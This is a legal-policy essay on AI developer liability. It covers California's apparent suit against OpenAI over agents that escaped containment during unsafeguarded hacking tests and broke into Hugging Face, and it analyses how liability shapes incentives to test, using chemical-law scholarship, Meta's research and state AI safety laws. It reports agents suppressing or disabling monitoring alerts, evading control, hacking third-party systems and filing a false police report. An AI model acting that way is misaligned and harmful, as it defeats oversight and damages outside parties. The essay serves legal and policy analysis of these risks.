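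The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. Their actual knowledge of the danger was central to the case. If the court expects similar proof here, the state will have to show that OpenAI knew of the danger, not only that it should have known, and the company's internal test records will matter even more.

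OpenAI could object that Hugging Face is a private business and that breaking into its computers did not interfere with any public right. The state argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. That argument depends more on what the other incidents involved and how likely another is than on the attack on Hugging Face.

Because Bonta wants an order about future conduct, evidence from after July is also relevant. According to Boone, Bonta cites an October report from OpenAI that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later one that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both suggest that the danger remains, though neither proves what OpenAI knew in July. OpenAI can use later evidence too. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it had strengthened its safeguards and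 published technical and independent reports, which might persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary.

### When the test causes the harm

In the dairy's case, an evaluation is evidence about a model that the developer later released, whereas at Hugging Face the evaluation itself was the hazard. This would make one part of a negligence claim much easier to prove. The alleged carelessness was in the containment and the agents got out, so the plaintiff would not have to prove what a missing test would have found or how the developer would have reacted. The plaintiff would still have to show that reasonable containment would have stopped the agents.

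The case also threatens the ordinary practice of testing models without safeguards. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while experimenting with the models. Testers have a good reason to do this, since a model's refusals can hide the ability they are trying to measure. If courts treated removing safeguards as careless in itself, developers would run weaker tests and release models they understood less well.

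The better criticism is that the containment did not match the danger. A laboratory can study a deadly virus without being careless if it keeps the virus inside. Similarly, a developer that removes a model's safeguards for a hacking test needs much stronger isolation and monitoring than it would for a mathematics test. Because it must choose the isolation before the test reveals how capable the model is, it has to plan for the strongest performance it can reasonably expect, judging by earlier models.

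If the state can prove its allegation about ignored warnings, that would be the strongest evidence of carelessness in the case. Once a developer sees signs that agents have escaped, pausing the tests for a few days to investigate is a small burden compared with the harm from an attack on another company. But the signs need to have been obvious in July to someone who didn't yet know what the agents would go on to do.

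### Whether every laboratory has the same problem

OpenAI complains that California has singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The firm filed it four days earlier for Public Citizen and other nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies. The nonprofits allege that after the Hugging Face incident, several of the defendants were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control.

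The nonprofits' opening examples all involve OpenAI or Anthropic. They say OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission. They accuse Anthropic's models of sending a false report to the Philadelphia police and getting past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. These allegations are based on news reports, and they do not show that Google, Meta or SpaceX had comparable incidents.

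Even if every laboratory has had such incidents, that would not be enough for OpenAI to defend its conduct as industry custom, which is not a complete defence anyway. Companies can have the same kind of failure while taking different levels of care. Two companies might both lose control of agents, one for 20 minutes inside a sealed network and the other for days on somebody else's servers. A court would need to compare how the companies isolated their tests, how closely they watched them and how quickly they noticed a failure. OpenAI was slow to notice, at least in July, when its victim noticed first.

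The argument is even weaker against the charge of deception, because competitors' difficulties do not make a company's own promises accurate. If OpenAI believed that no laboratory could reliably control its agents, the state will ask why the company told the public that its own safeguards were strong.

The same argument also helps plaintiffs prove foreseeability, because a reasonable laboratory should anticipate a danger that every major laboratory has identified. In California's case, however, if the other companies recognised the problem only after the Hugging Face incident, their incidents are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known when it started the test. The state needs evidence from before July, such as OpenAI's own earlier losses of control. A developer whose agents break into another company's computers in 2027 will not be able to use the timing as an excuse, and the victim's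 lawyers could quote OpenAI's statement to show that the whole industry knew of the danger.

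## Whether liability discourages companies from learning about risks

California's case against OpenAI relies heavily on what the company learned about its own agents, including a count of escapes that the state says came from company officials. Lawyers at other developers might conclude that their companies would be legally safer if they didn't count escapes.

### The argument from toxic chemicals

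Legal scholars analysed this problem for chemicals in the 1990s. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and blamed this partly on the courts. Someone who gets cancer decades after working with a chemical has to produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, the victim usually has no case, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". Victims usually cannot rely on government research instead, because government programmes test few chemicals and a single study can take six to eight years.

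The other half of the argument is that liability imposes a "penalty for knowledge". A company that finds a danger produces the evidence that future plaintiffs need, and a company that tests thoroughly and finds nothing cannot rely on that testing to protect it. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose testing was state of the art at the time, but others do not, and plaintiffs can usually choose where to sue. Even in a state that allows this defence, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short.

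Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with another three million. Nobody can reasonably blame a company for not doing that, but they can blame it for not doing a basic animal study. Courts make the victim bear the consequences of both kinds of ignorance. In AI, nobody can test how a model will behave in every possible situation, but an engineer can find out whether it will write a computer worm by asking it to.

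Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation*, published the same year, makes a similar argument about why a self-interested company may decide against testing its products and publishing the results. Both scholars wanted courts to stop requiring victims of toxic products to prove causation when the manufacturer had not tested properly, and to require the manufacturer to prove that its product had not caused the injury.

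Pierce, in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, accepted that liability deters testing and that the harm from this could be substantial, but thought that proposals to base liability only on whether a company had tested adequately would do more harm. Courts would have to decide how much testing was enough, and the options range from a simple bacterial test for under $10,000 to the testing and development of a new drug, at an estimated average of $231 million. Pierce imagines a cancer patient who has drunk orange juice and coffee every morning for ten years. Both drinks naturally contain substances that cause cancer in animals, so under the proposals he could sue the companies that sold them, with a good chance of winning. Juries in AI cases would face a similarly wide range of possible tests, which is a good reason not to make adequate testing the only issue in a case.

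Wagner's argument also may not apply to injuries that appear soon after exposure, or to rare diseases that doctors can trace to one substance, because causation is much easier to prove in those cases. It should also be easier to prove for the dairy's ruined computers and the chatbot user's damaged liver, at least if somebody kept the logs. Depression among people who talk to chatbots for hours a day is more like cancer, because it develops slowly, has many causes and is common even among people who don't use chatbots. If Wagner is right, companies should be most tempted to remain ignorant of these gradual psychological harms.

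Ramakrishnan argues that liability may discourage AI developers from learning about risks. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and the prospect of being sued strengthens those reasons. Test records that show a developer took care can also help plaintiffs prove that it knew about a risk and caused the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for chemicals or cars, whose makers also face pressure from regulators to test.

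That comparison probably makes chemical regulation look more effective than it was. Wagner found that most chemicals were still untested 21 years after Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to require tests. Ramakrishnan also mentions recent California and New York laws that require leading AI developers to adopt safety protocols, so AI developers face some such pressure too.

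### What a company saves by not testing

A simplified example shows how the incentive works. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes $500 million of harm. Safeguards that prevent the harm cost $100 million, and a perfect test for the danger costs $5 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

If the company releases the model untested and without safeguards, the expected harm is $50 million. Testing costs $5 million, and the company then has a one in ten chance of also paying $100 million for safeguards, so it spends $15 million on average. This avoids the $50 million of expected harm, so society gains $35 million on average.

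The company's financial incentive to test depends on when it must pay for the harm. If courts hold it liable only for dangers it actually knew about, it can skip testing, owe nothing for the harm, and save $15 million.

If courts also ask what a test would have shown, the expected cost of an untested release is $50 million multiplied by the chance that the company will be held liable for any harm. Testing is cheaper if that chance exceeds 30%. But if victims have a 60% chance of tracing the harm to the model and then a 40% chance of persuading a court that the company should have tested, the company has only a 24% chance of having to pay, so it will not test.

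False alarms make testing less attractive. Suppose the test still catches every dangerous model but also flags 20% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it flags the 10 dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 safe ones, so the company now needs safeguards 28% of the time. Testing then costs an average of $33 million, and the company will test only if the chance of liability exceeds 66%. Society still gains an average of $17 million from the test.

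The company cannot sensibly avoid this cost by ignoring positive results. A flagged model has a 36% chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm is about $179 million, compared with $100 million for the safeguards. But the company could run a second test on flagged models. If that test also costs $5 million, is equally accurate and gives false alarms independently of the first, the average cost falls to $20 million.

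| What courts ask, and what tests are available | Average cost of testing | Chance of liability above which the company tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the company knew; perfect test | $15 million | It never tests |
| Also what a test would have shown; perfect test | $15 million | 30% |
| The same, with 20% false alarms | $33 million | 66% |
| The same, with a second test of flagged models | $20 million | 40% |

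Better tests reduce the number of harmless models that need expensive safeguards, and they give companies more reason to test at all.

The example can also include Wagner's penalty for knowledge. Suppose the test is perfect but the safeguards stop only 95% of the harm. A dangerous model would then still cause $25 million of harm, or $2.5 million on average. If the test record makes the company certain to pay for that harm, the threshold rises from 30% to 35%. If the jury also awards punitive damages of three times the compensation, the threshold reaches 50%. A company that has installed good safeguards is unlikely to face punitive damages, but its lawyers may still worry about them.

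All of this assumes that a company cares only about money. Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the leading AI developers, but that it would be equally unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other companies that make dangerous products.

### Why strict liability does not remove the problem

If the company in the example were certain to pay for any harm under strict liability, an untested release would cost it the full $50 million on average, so it would spend $15 million on testing and safeguards. Shavell (1992) reached the same conclusion in general terms in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise his result as showing that strict liability leads companies to gather the socially best amount of information. Whether a negligence rule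 does so depends on its details, including whether a court considers the company's decision to remain uninformed or only its precautions.

A negligence rule can even encourage companies to investigate risks too much. In another 1992 article, Louis Kaplow and Shavell pointed out that someone who meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Information that helps a company just meet the standard can therefore be worth more to the company than to society.

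Wagner objects that Shavell's analysis of strict liability assumes the victims have another source of information about the danger. If they don't, a company that never investigates may never have to pay, because strict liability still requires proof that the product caused the injury. In the example, if the victims could prove this only 20% of the time, not testing would cost the company $10 million and testing would cost $15 million. Under either strict liability or negligence, testing costs the company less only if victims can prove their case more than 30% of the time. That threshold is easier to reach under strict liability because victims don't have to prove carelessness, but this will not help those who cannot trace the harm to the model.

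Ramakrishnan gives two more reasons to doubt that strict liability would solve the problem. Evidence that a company knew of a danger would still increase what it pays, through punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. And once liability no longer depends on carelessness, evidence of causation becomes even more harmful to the company, giving it more reason not to create such evidence.

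This could happen when a developer chooses between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model on its own servers. Suppose an attack causes $100 million of damage, and the victim has an 80% chance of tracing it to a hosted model, which leaves logs, but only a 20% chance of tracing it to a downloaded one. Suppose also that a jury would find the developer careless 20% of the time for hosting the model and 90% of the time for publishing it. Under negligence, the developer can expect to pay $16 million if it hosts the model and $18 million if it publishes the weights, so hosting is slightly cheaper. Under strict liability, the figures are $80 million and $20 million, so publishing is much cheaper. Even if publishing doubled the damage from an attack, a developer under strict liability would still prefer it.

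Those numbers support Ramakrishnan's point. If victims could trace harm from downloaded models nearly as often as harm from hosted ones, strict liability would no longer encourage developers to publish. The incentive exists because a company pays little for harm that can't be traced to it, and neither rule changes that.

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that companies learn more about their products' risks when the law lets them withhold bad results. A company that can publicize good results and withhold bad ones has less to lose by testing. This holds both without liability and under negligence, while under strict liability the company is indifferent to whether it has to disclose. American discovery removes part of this right to stay silent, but only after somebody has sued. A company that expects lawsuits might therefore test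 less than one that expects none, even if neither has a legal duty to publish.

### Deliberate ignorance

The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses the problem of companies that avoid learning about risks. Under this doctrine, a court treats a person as knowing a fact if the person believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The US Supreme Court stated these two requirements in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A company had bought a rival's deep fryer in Hong Kong and copied nearly everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling the lawyer that it had copied a rival's. The Court held that a jury could find that the company had been wilfully blind to the patent.

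*Global-Tech* is a patent case that borrows from criminal law, so a state court might apply willful blindness differently in an injury lawsuit. A court that followed the Supreme Court could find the developer in the dairy's case willfully blind if its engineers had said that the model could probably write worms and a manager had cancelled the hacking test to avoid having a record. Cancelling the test because it was expensive would not be enough, nor would failing to think of worms at all.

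Wilful blindness adds little to an ordinary negligence claim, because constructive knowledge already covers what a reasonable developer would have found out. It matters more where the law requires actual knowledge, as it may in California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI. There it closes part of the gap shown in the first row of the table, where a company faces no legal penalty for ignorance.

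Such a claim is hard to prove because someone has to show that the manager suspected the danger, and a manager who takes care to avoid a test may also avoid mentioning those suspicions in an email. A claim is therefore most likely to succeed against a company where staff raised concerns in writing before anyone told them to stop, and much less likely to succeed against one that never hires people who would raise such concerns.

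Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes going further, with liability rules that make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. The proposal builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court could make a defendant pay for the missing research. That could help future victims even when the plaintiff cannot prove what caused the injury.

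### Why companies test anyway

A developer that skips a test gives up evidence that it took care and may breach its duty to test. It also has reasons to test that have little to do with courts.

An AI developer's most important reason to test its models despite the liability risk is probably that it needs the results to run its business. It can hardly sell a coding model without knowing how well the model writes and attacks software, because that ability is much of what customers pay for. It also needs to know whether its latest training run worked. A chemical company, by contrast, can sell a solvent for decades without knowing whether it causes cancer. Wagner's problem therefore affects capability evaluations much less than toxicity tests, at least for abilities that are both useful and dangerous.

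A developer has less commercial reason to study harms that its customers do not notice, or that they even enjoy. A company that measures how long people use its chatbot will learn whether they like it, but not whether it makes some of them delusional. When OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it had plenty of information about users' preferences but no specific test for sycophancy.

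Concern about reputation can make a company more or less willing to look for risks. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the bad publicity from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they might lose. A company that fears embarrassment may avoid tests that could produce alarming headlines. But a company usually looks worse if customers catch it hiding a danger than if it finds the danger and fixes it.

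Insurance also has an ambiguous effect on whether companies test. Suppose the company in the example faces a 40% chance of liability, so its expected cost without testing is $20 million. With a perfect test, it will pay $5 million nine times out of ten and $105 million one time in ten, for an average of $15 million. A cautious company might still prefer to buy insurance for a certain $20 million and not test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the chance of getting the expensive result "classification risk", and show that it can give information a negative value for a company that can buy insurance instead.

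Insurers can counter this by charging less to companies that test or by raising the premium after a claim. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that most liability policies come up for renewal every year, so a company with a bad record may soon pay more. Their earlier work found that companies have reason to learn about their risks when insurers cannot tell which ones have done so. When insurers can tell, companies may have an incentive either to learn or to avoid learning. An AI developer might therefore test less if its insurer asks for all its test results than if the insurer requires particular tests before offering cover.

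### The studies in chemical companies' files

The Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to tell the EPA promptly when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. In 1991, the agency set up a programme under which companies that searched their old files and handed over studies they should have reported would pay a fixed penalty for each one, up to a total of $1 million per company. Outside the programme, the penalty for a single violation could be up to $25,000 a day. More than 100 companies joined and produced more than 10,000 studies and reports.

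This is good evidence that the size of a penalty affects what companies disclose. The companies already had the studies, and they disclosed them because the penalty for admitting this was limited. Some had an innocent explanation for at least part of the backlog, because the agency's guidance was unclear about which results were serious enough to report.

The programme is much weaker evidence that companies avoid testing. If anything, it suggests that they had tested more than outsiders could see, so surveys of the available research may have overstated how many chemicals nobody had studied. The programme also concerned regulatory fines and did not protect companies from lawsuits by injured people, but some companies were evidently still willing to hand over their studies.

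An AI developer could follow the same pattern by testing thoroughly for its own purposes and saying little about the results. The public would then know less, and so would developers of similar models, who might have acted on the information.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the clearest recent example of a company harmed by its own research. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published findings from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for most other problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

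Court filings that became public in November 2025 described a stronger study. In 2020, Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and according to the filings it told staff that negative press coverage had influenced the participants. One employee compared keeping quiet about the results to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

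In a case brought by the District of Columbia against Meta, a local trial judge, Yvonne Williams, found in October 2025 that the company's lawyers had advised its researchers to "block" or "button up" findings about harm to teenagers to limit its liability. Attorney-client privilege does not protect legal advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud, and Williams held that this exception applied to some of the communications. Meta said the discussions were routine and that it had not deleted any findings.

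This ruling matters to any AI developer that plans to manage its test results through its lawyers. If a lawyer advises changing a result to hide the danger from the public or a court, the company may lose privilege over that advice, and a jury may then see a document more damaging to the company than the original study.

Two juries decided against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman known in court as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility, and awarded her $6 million, half in punitive damages. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties after finding that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms.

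A much larger trial began in federal court in Oakland that summer. The states wanted around $200 billion (Education Week, *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction*, 2026). On 26 August, their attorneys general announced that Meta would pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The more exact figure is a maximum of $16.8 billion (Clausen and Fernandez, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, 2026). The measures include daily time limits and a block on notifications during the school day (Arundel, *3 things districts need to know*, 2026). Meta still faces lawsuits elsewhere (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026).

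Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the $17 billion Meta paid was due to its research. The states also had evidence about the design of the apps and about what Meta told the public. But a company lawyer could easily conclude that Meta would have been better off without the studies. Alternatively, Meta's mistake may have been to learn of a possible danger, do too little about it and reassure the public anyway. In that case, accepting the daily time limits in 2020 instead of 2026 would have cost Meta far less.

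Some evidence suggests that Meta drew the first lesson. Just after the 2021 leak, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, considered changing the company's approach to research on social issues, according to an email that emerged through New Mexico's case. He observed that Apple did not seem to study such issues and attracted less criticism. In September 2025, former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that after the leak, the company's lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said the lawyers had screened studies and discouraged them from collecting certain data. Meta denied suppressing research and said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in that part of the company on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being.

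Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can approve many studies while steering researchers away from the most awkward questions. The number of studies is therefore a poor measure of whether liability has discouraged research. Better evidence would be which proposals the lawyers rejected and whether the approved studies could have detected serious harm.

The timing also complicates the argument about liability. Zuckerberg's email was about criticism in the press, and it came two years before most of the states sued. A company fully immune from lawsuits would still have had reason to worry about another leak. Lawsuits seem to have added to a retreat that bad publicity began.

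### Whether AI developers are doing the same

Ramakrishnan argues from incentives and from experience with toxic substances that liability might lead AI developers to test less, but cites no known case of a developer cancelling a test on legal advice. Rane similarly calls it a paradox that the people best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour have the least incentive to look for it. Neither measures whether any developer has tested less.

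OpenAI's public conduct is some evidence against the strongest version of this prediction. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued it over their son's suicide, the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people. OpenAI also reported that its latest model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version, and said it would add tests for emotional reliance to its standard pre-release checks.

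OpenAI counted those users and published the number in the middle of a lawsuit, which a company intent on ignorance would not have done. The lawsuit may even have encouraged it to look, since families had already accused it of ignoring a danger and it had little to gain by not investigating. Regulators and the press were also putting pressure on the company. Publishing the number served OpenAI's interests too, because it let the company present the problem together with an improvement.

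The same is true of later disclosures. When OpenAI published the honeypot results in 2026, it could show GPT-5.6 Sol's bad score alongside a much better one for the new model. Releasing a bad score is easier when a good one has replaced it. Publishing a bad result about a model that the company still sells and has not fixed would be a better sign of openness. OpenAI's announcement that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity came fairly close, though the company had not yet released the model.

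Developers publish many more evaluations now than in 2024, even though the number of lawsuits has grown quickly. Liability may still discourage testing, which might have grown faster without it. More capable models need more tests, and published safety frameworks commit developers to running them. Most of these evaluations concern hacking, biological weapons and autonomy, where commercial need and public commitments are strongest. A chilling effect would be easier to find in research on slow psychological harm, which resembles the cases that worried Wagner.

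Liability may also change how staff write about their tests before it changes which tests they run. An engineer who would have written that a model "can build a working worm" might instead write that it "showed some capability in this area", or raise the matter in a meeting where nobody takes notes. The developer would still know roughly what its model can do, so it would lose less than if it cancelled the test. But vague reports make it harder for the people who approve a release to understand the danger, and for anyone to learn from the result later.

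Court cases may eventually supply better evidence. Test plans from before and after a major lawsuit would show whether a developer dropped particular tests, and messages might show why. The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases have reason to request such records because they allege that OpenAI cut its testing of GPT-4o. But they say OpenAI did so to launch before Google's event, so the motive would be commercial pressure rather than fear of liability.

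## Laws that require testing or protect those who test

A legislature can encourage testing without relying on the threat of lawsuits. In the earlier example, a company with a 24% chance of paying for any harm did not test, because an untested release cost it $12 million on average and testing cost $15 million. A law could require the company to test, shield it from liability if it does, keep its results out of court, or make it pay more if it doesn't. Some developers have also begun to let outsiders do some of the testing.

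### Required testing and disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

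SB 53 requires developers to follow the thresholds and testing methods they choose for themselves, but it does not prescribe any specific test. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise less, but a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the developer relaxed a threshold, a plaintiff would then have a dated explanation of why.

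New York's RAISE Act is now nearly the same as California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026)). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

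In July 2026, Illinois added a new requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

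The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for the tests themselves. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document that testing. Developers can use the EU's code of practice to show compliance. The code calls for them to elicit a model's capabilities as well as likely attackers could and, with some exceptions, to use outside evaluators.

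| Law | When the main duties apply | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | The same, plus an annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
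| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | State-of-the-art evaluation and risk reduction | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small. Even if the company in the example were certain to pay a $1 million fine for not testing, an untested release would cost it $13 million, still less than $15 million. A European fine could reach €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue.

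At the federal level, AI companies have made voluntary commitments that carry no penalties. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards exist. A state could still argue that a company deceived the public if it announced an audit and never had one.

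An audit's value depends partly on who controls the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

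Illinois has adopted only part of that design. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit checks whether the company met its own commitments, so a company that never promised to test for worms can pass without testing for them.

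### What breaking or obeying these rules proves

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the attorneys general can enforce the three state laws. The dairy therefore cannot sue a developer just for breaking one of them. It can still sue for ordinary negligence, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave existing remedies in place, and it can try to use the violation as evidence.

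Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court can treat the violation of a statute as negligence. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy that a man was driving at night without the lights required by statute. New York's highest court held that the unexcused violation was negligence. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut. In either state, the statute must aim to prevent the kind of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim.

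The dairy would probably fail that test. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A criminal who orders a worm and releases it himself is arguably overseeing the attack. If so, the definition excludes the harm, no matter how many dairies the worm reaches.

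The dairy could still show the jury that the developer broke its published framework, as it could with any internal safety rule.

Complying with a statute is weaker evidence of care than violating one is of negligence. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, compliance does not prevent a finding of negligence, since statutes usually set a minimum. Compliance with the state AI laws shows mainly that a developer did what it said it would do. Compliance with the EU's duty to use state-of-the-art methods would be stronger evidence of care, because a developer cannot meet that duty by choosing an easy test.

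European claimants face a similar problem. The AI Act does not itself give injured people a right to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. The Product Liability Directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaks certain safety rules, but the chatbot user with the damaged liver would have trouble showing that a duty to test for systemic risk was meant to protect her from bad advice about a cold remedy.

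The state laws may help plaintiffs mainly through the records they create. California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted versions for five years. Illinois requires them to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. SB 53 also requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, but the exemption is not a privilege, so a court can still order a developer to produce its copy.

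Incident reports may be rarer than the laws' supporters hope. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, but it might qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute that the break-in meets that description.

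SB 53 also protects some testers from retaliation. A developer may not punish an employee responsible for assessing critical safety risks who, with reasonable cause, warns the authorities or certain colleagues of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning.

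Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and share the reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. This could matter a great deal for punitive damages, because officers and directors would find it much harder to say they never saw a warning that went through the quarterly process.

### Safe harbours for developers

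A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if the developer meets stated conditions. Ball proposes one in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort claims, like the dairy's, over customers' misuse of their models.

Ball expects courts to extend liability to AI whether or not legislatures act, and thinks it safer for the industry to strike a bargain first. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests a looser arrangement in which meeting industry best practices could bring an effective safe harbour. A start-up with a better idea could ignore those practices and rely on its insurance. Ball admits that limits on liability might not last, because courts have tended to widen it over time.

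A safe harbour can also remove what Wagner calls the penalty for knowledge. In the earlier example, without that penalty, the company would test if its chance of liability was above 30%. The penalty raised this threshold to 35%, or to 50% with punitive damages. Immunity for companies that test would bring it back to 30%.

A safe harbour would not, however, change the decision of the company whose chance of liability is 24%, because that company already pays less by not testing. Since immunity is worth only as much as the liability it removes, a safe harbour works best where courts are otherwise strict. This is a difficulty for anyone who supports one mainly to keep liability low.

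California considered a strong version and then dropped it. In April 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the bill as giving civil immunity for harm from models that a state-approved private body had certified. Pillsbury calls the protection an affirmative defence, with an exception for intentional misconduct. A legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) calls it a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. True immunity would end the dairy's case, while a rebuttable presumption would let the dairy argue that the certifier's hacking test was poor.

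The version of SB 813 that became law on 9 September 2026 has no safe harbour. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert AI auditors, but developers don't have to hire them. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Most courts would probably have treated a good audit that way even without the law.

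At the federal level, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, makes an error by using its AI product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish, and keep up to date, documentation that includes the product's known failure modes. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the protection. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

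The RISE Act would reward disclosure more than testing, because a developer that looks for few failure modes will have few to publish. The bill's word "known" does not clearly cover failure modes the developer should have found. The bill would not affect the dairy or the chatbot user, since neither was the client of a professional using the model.

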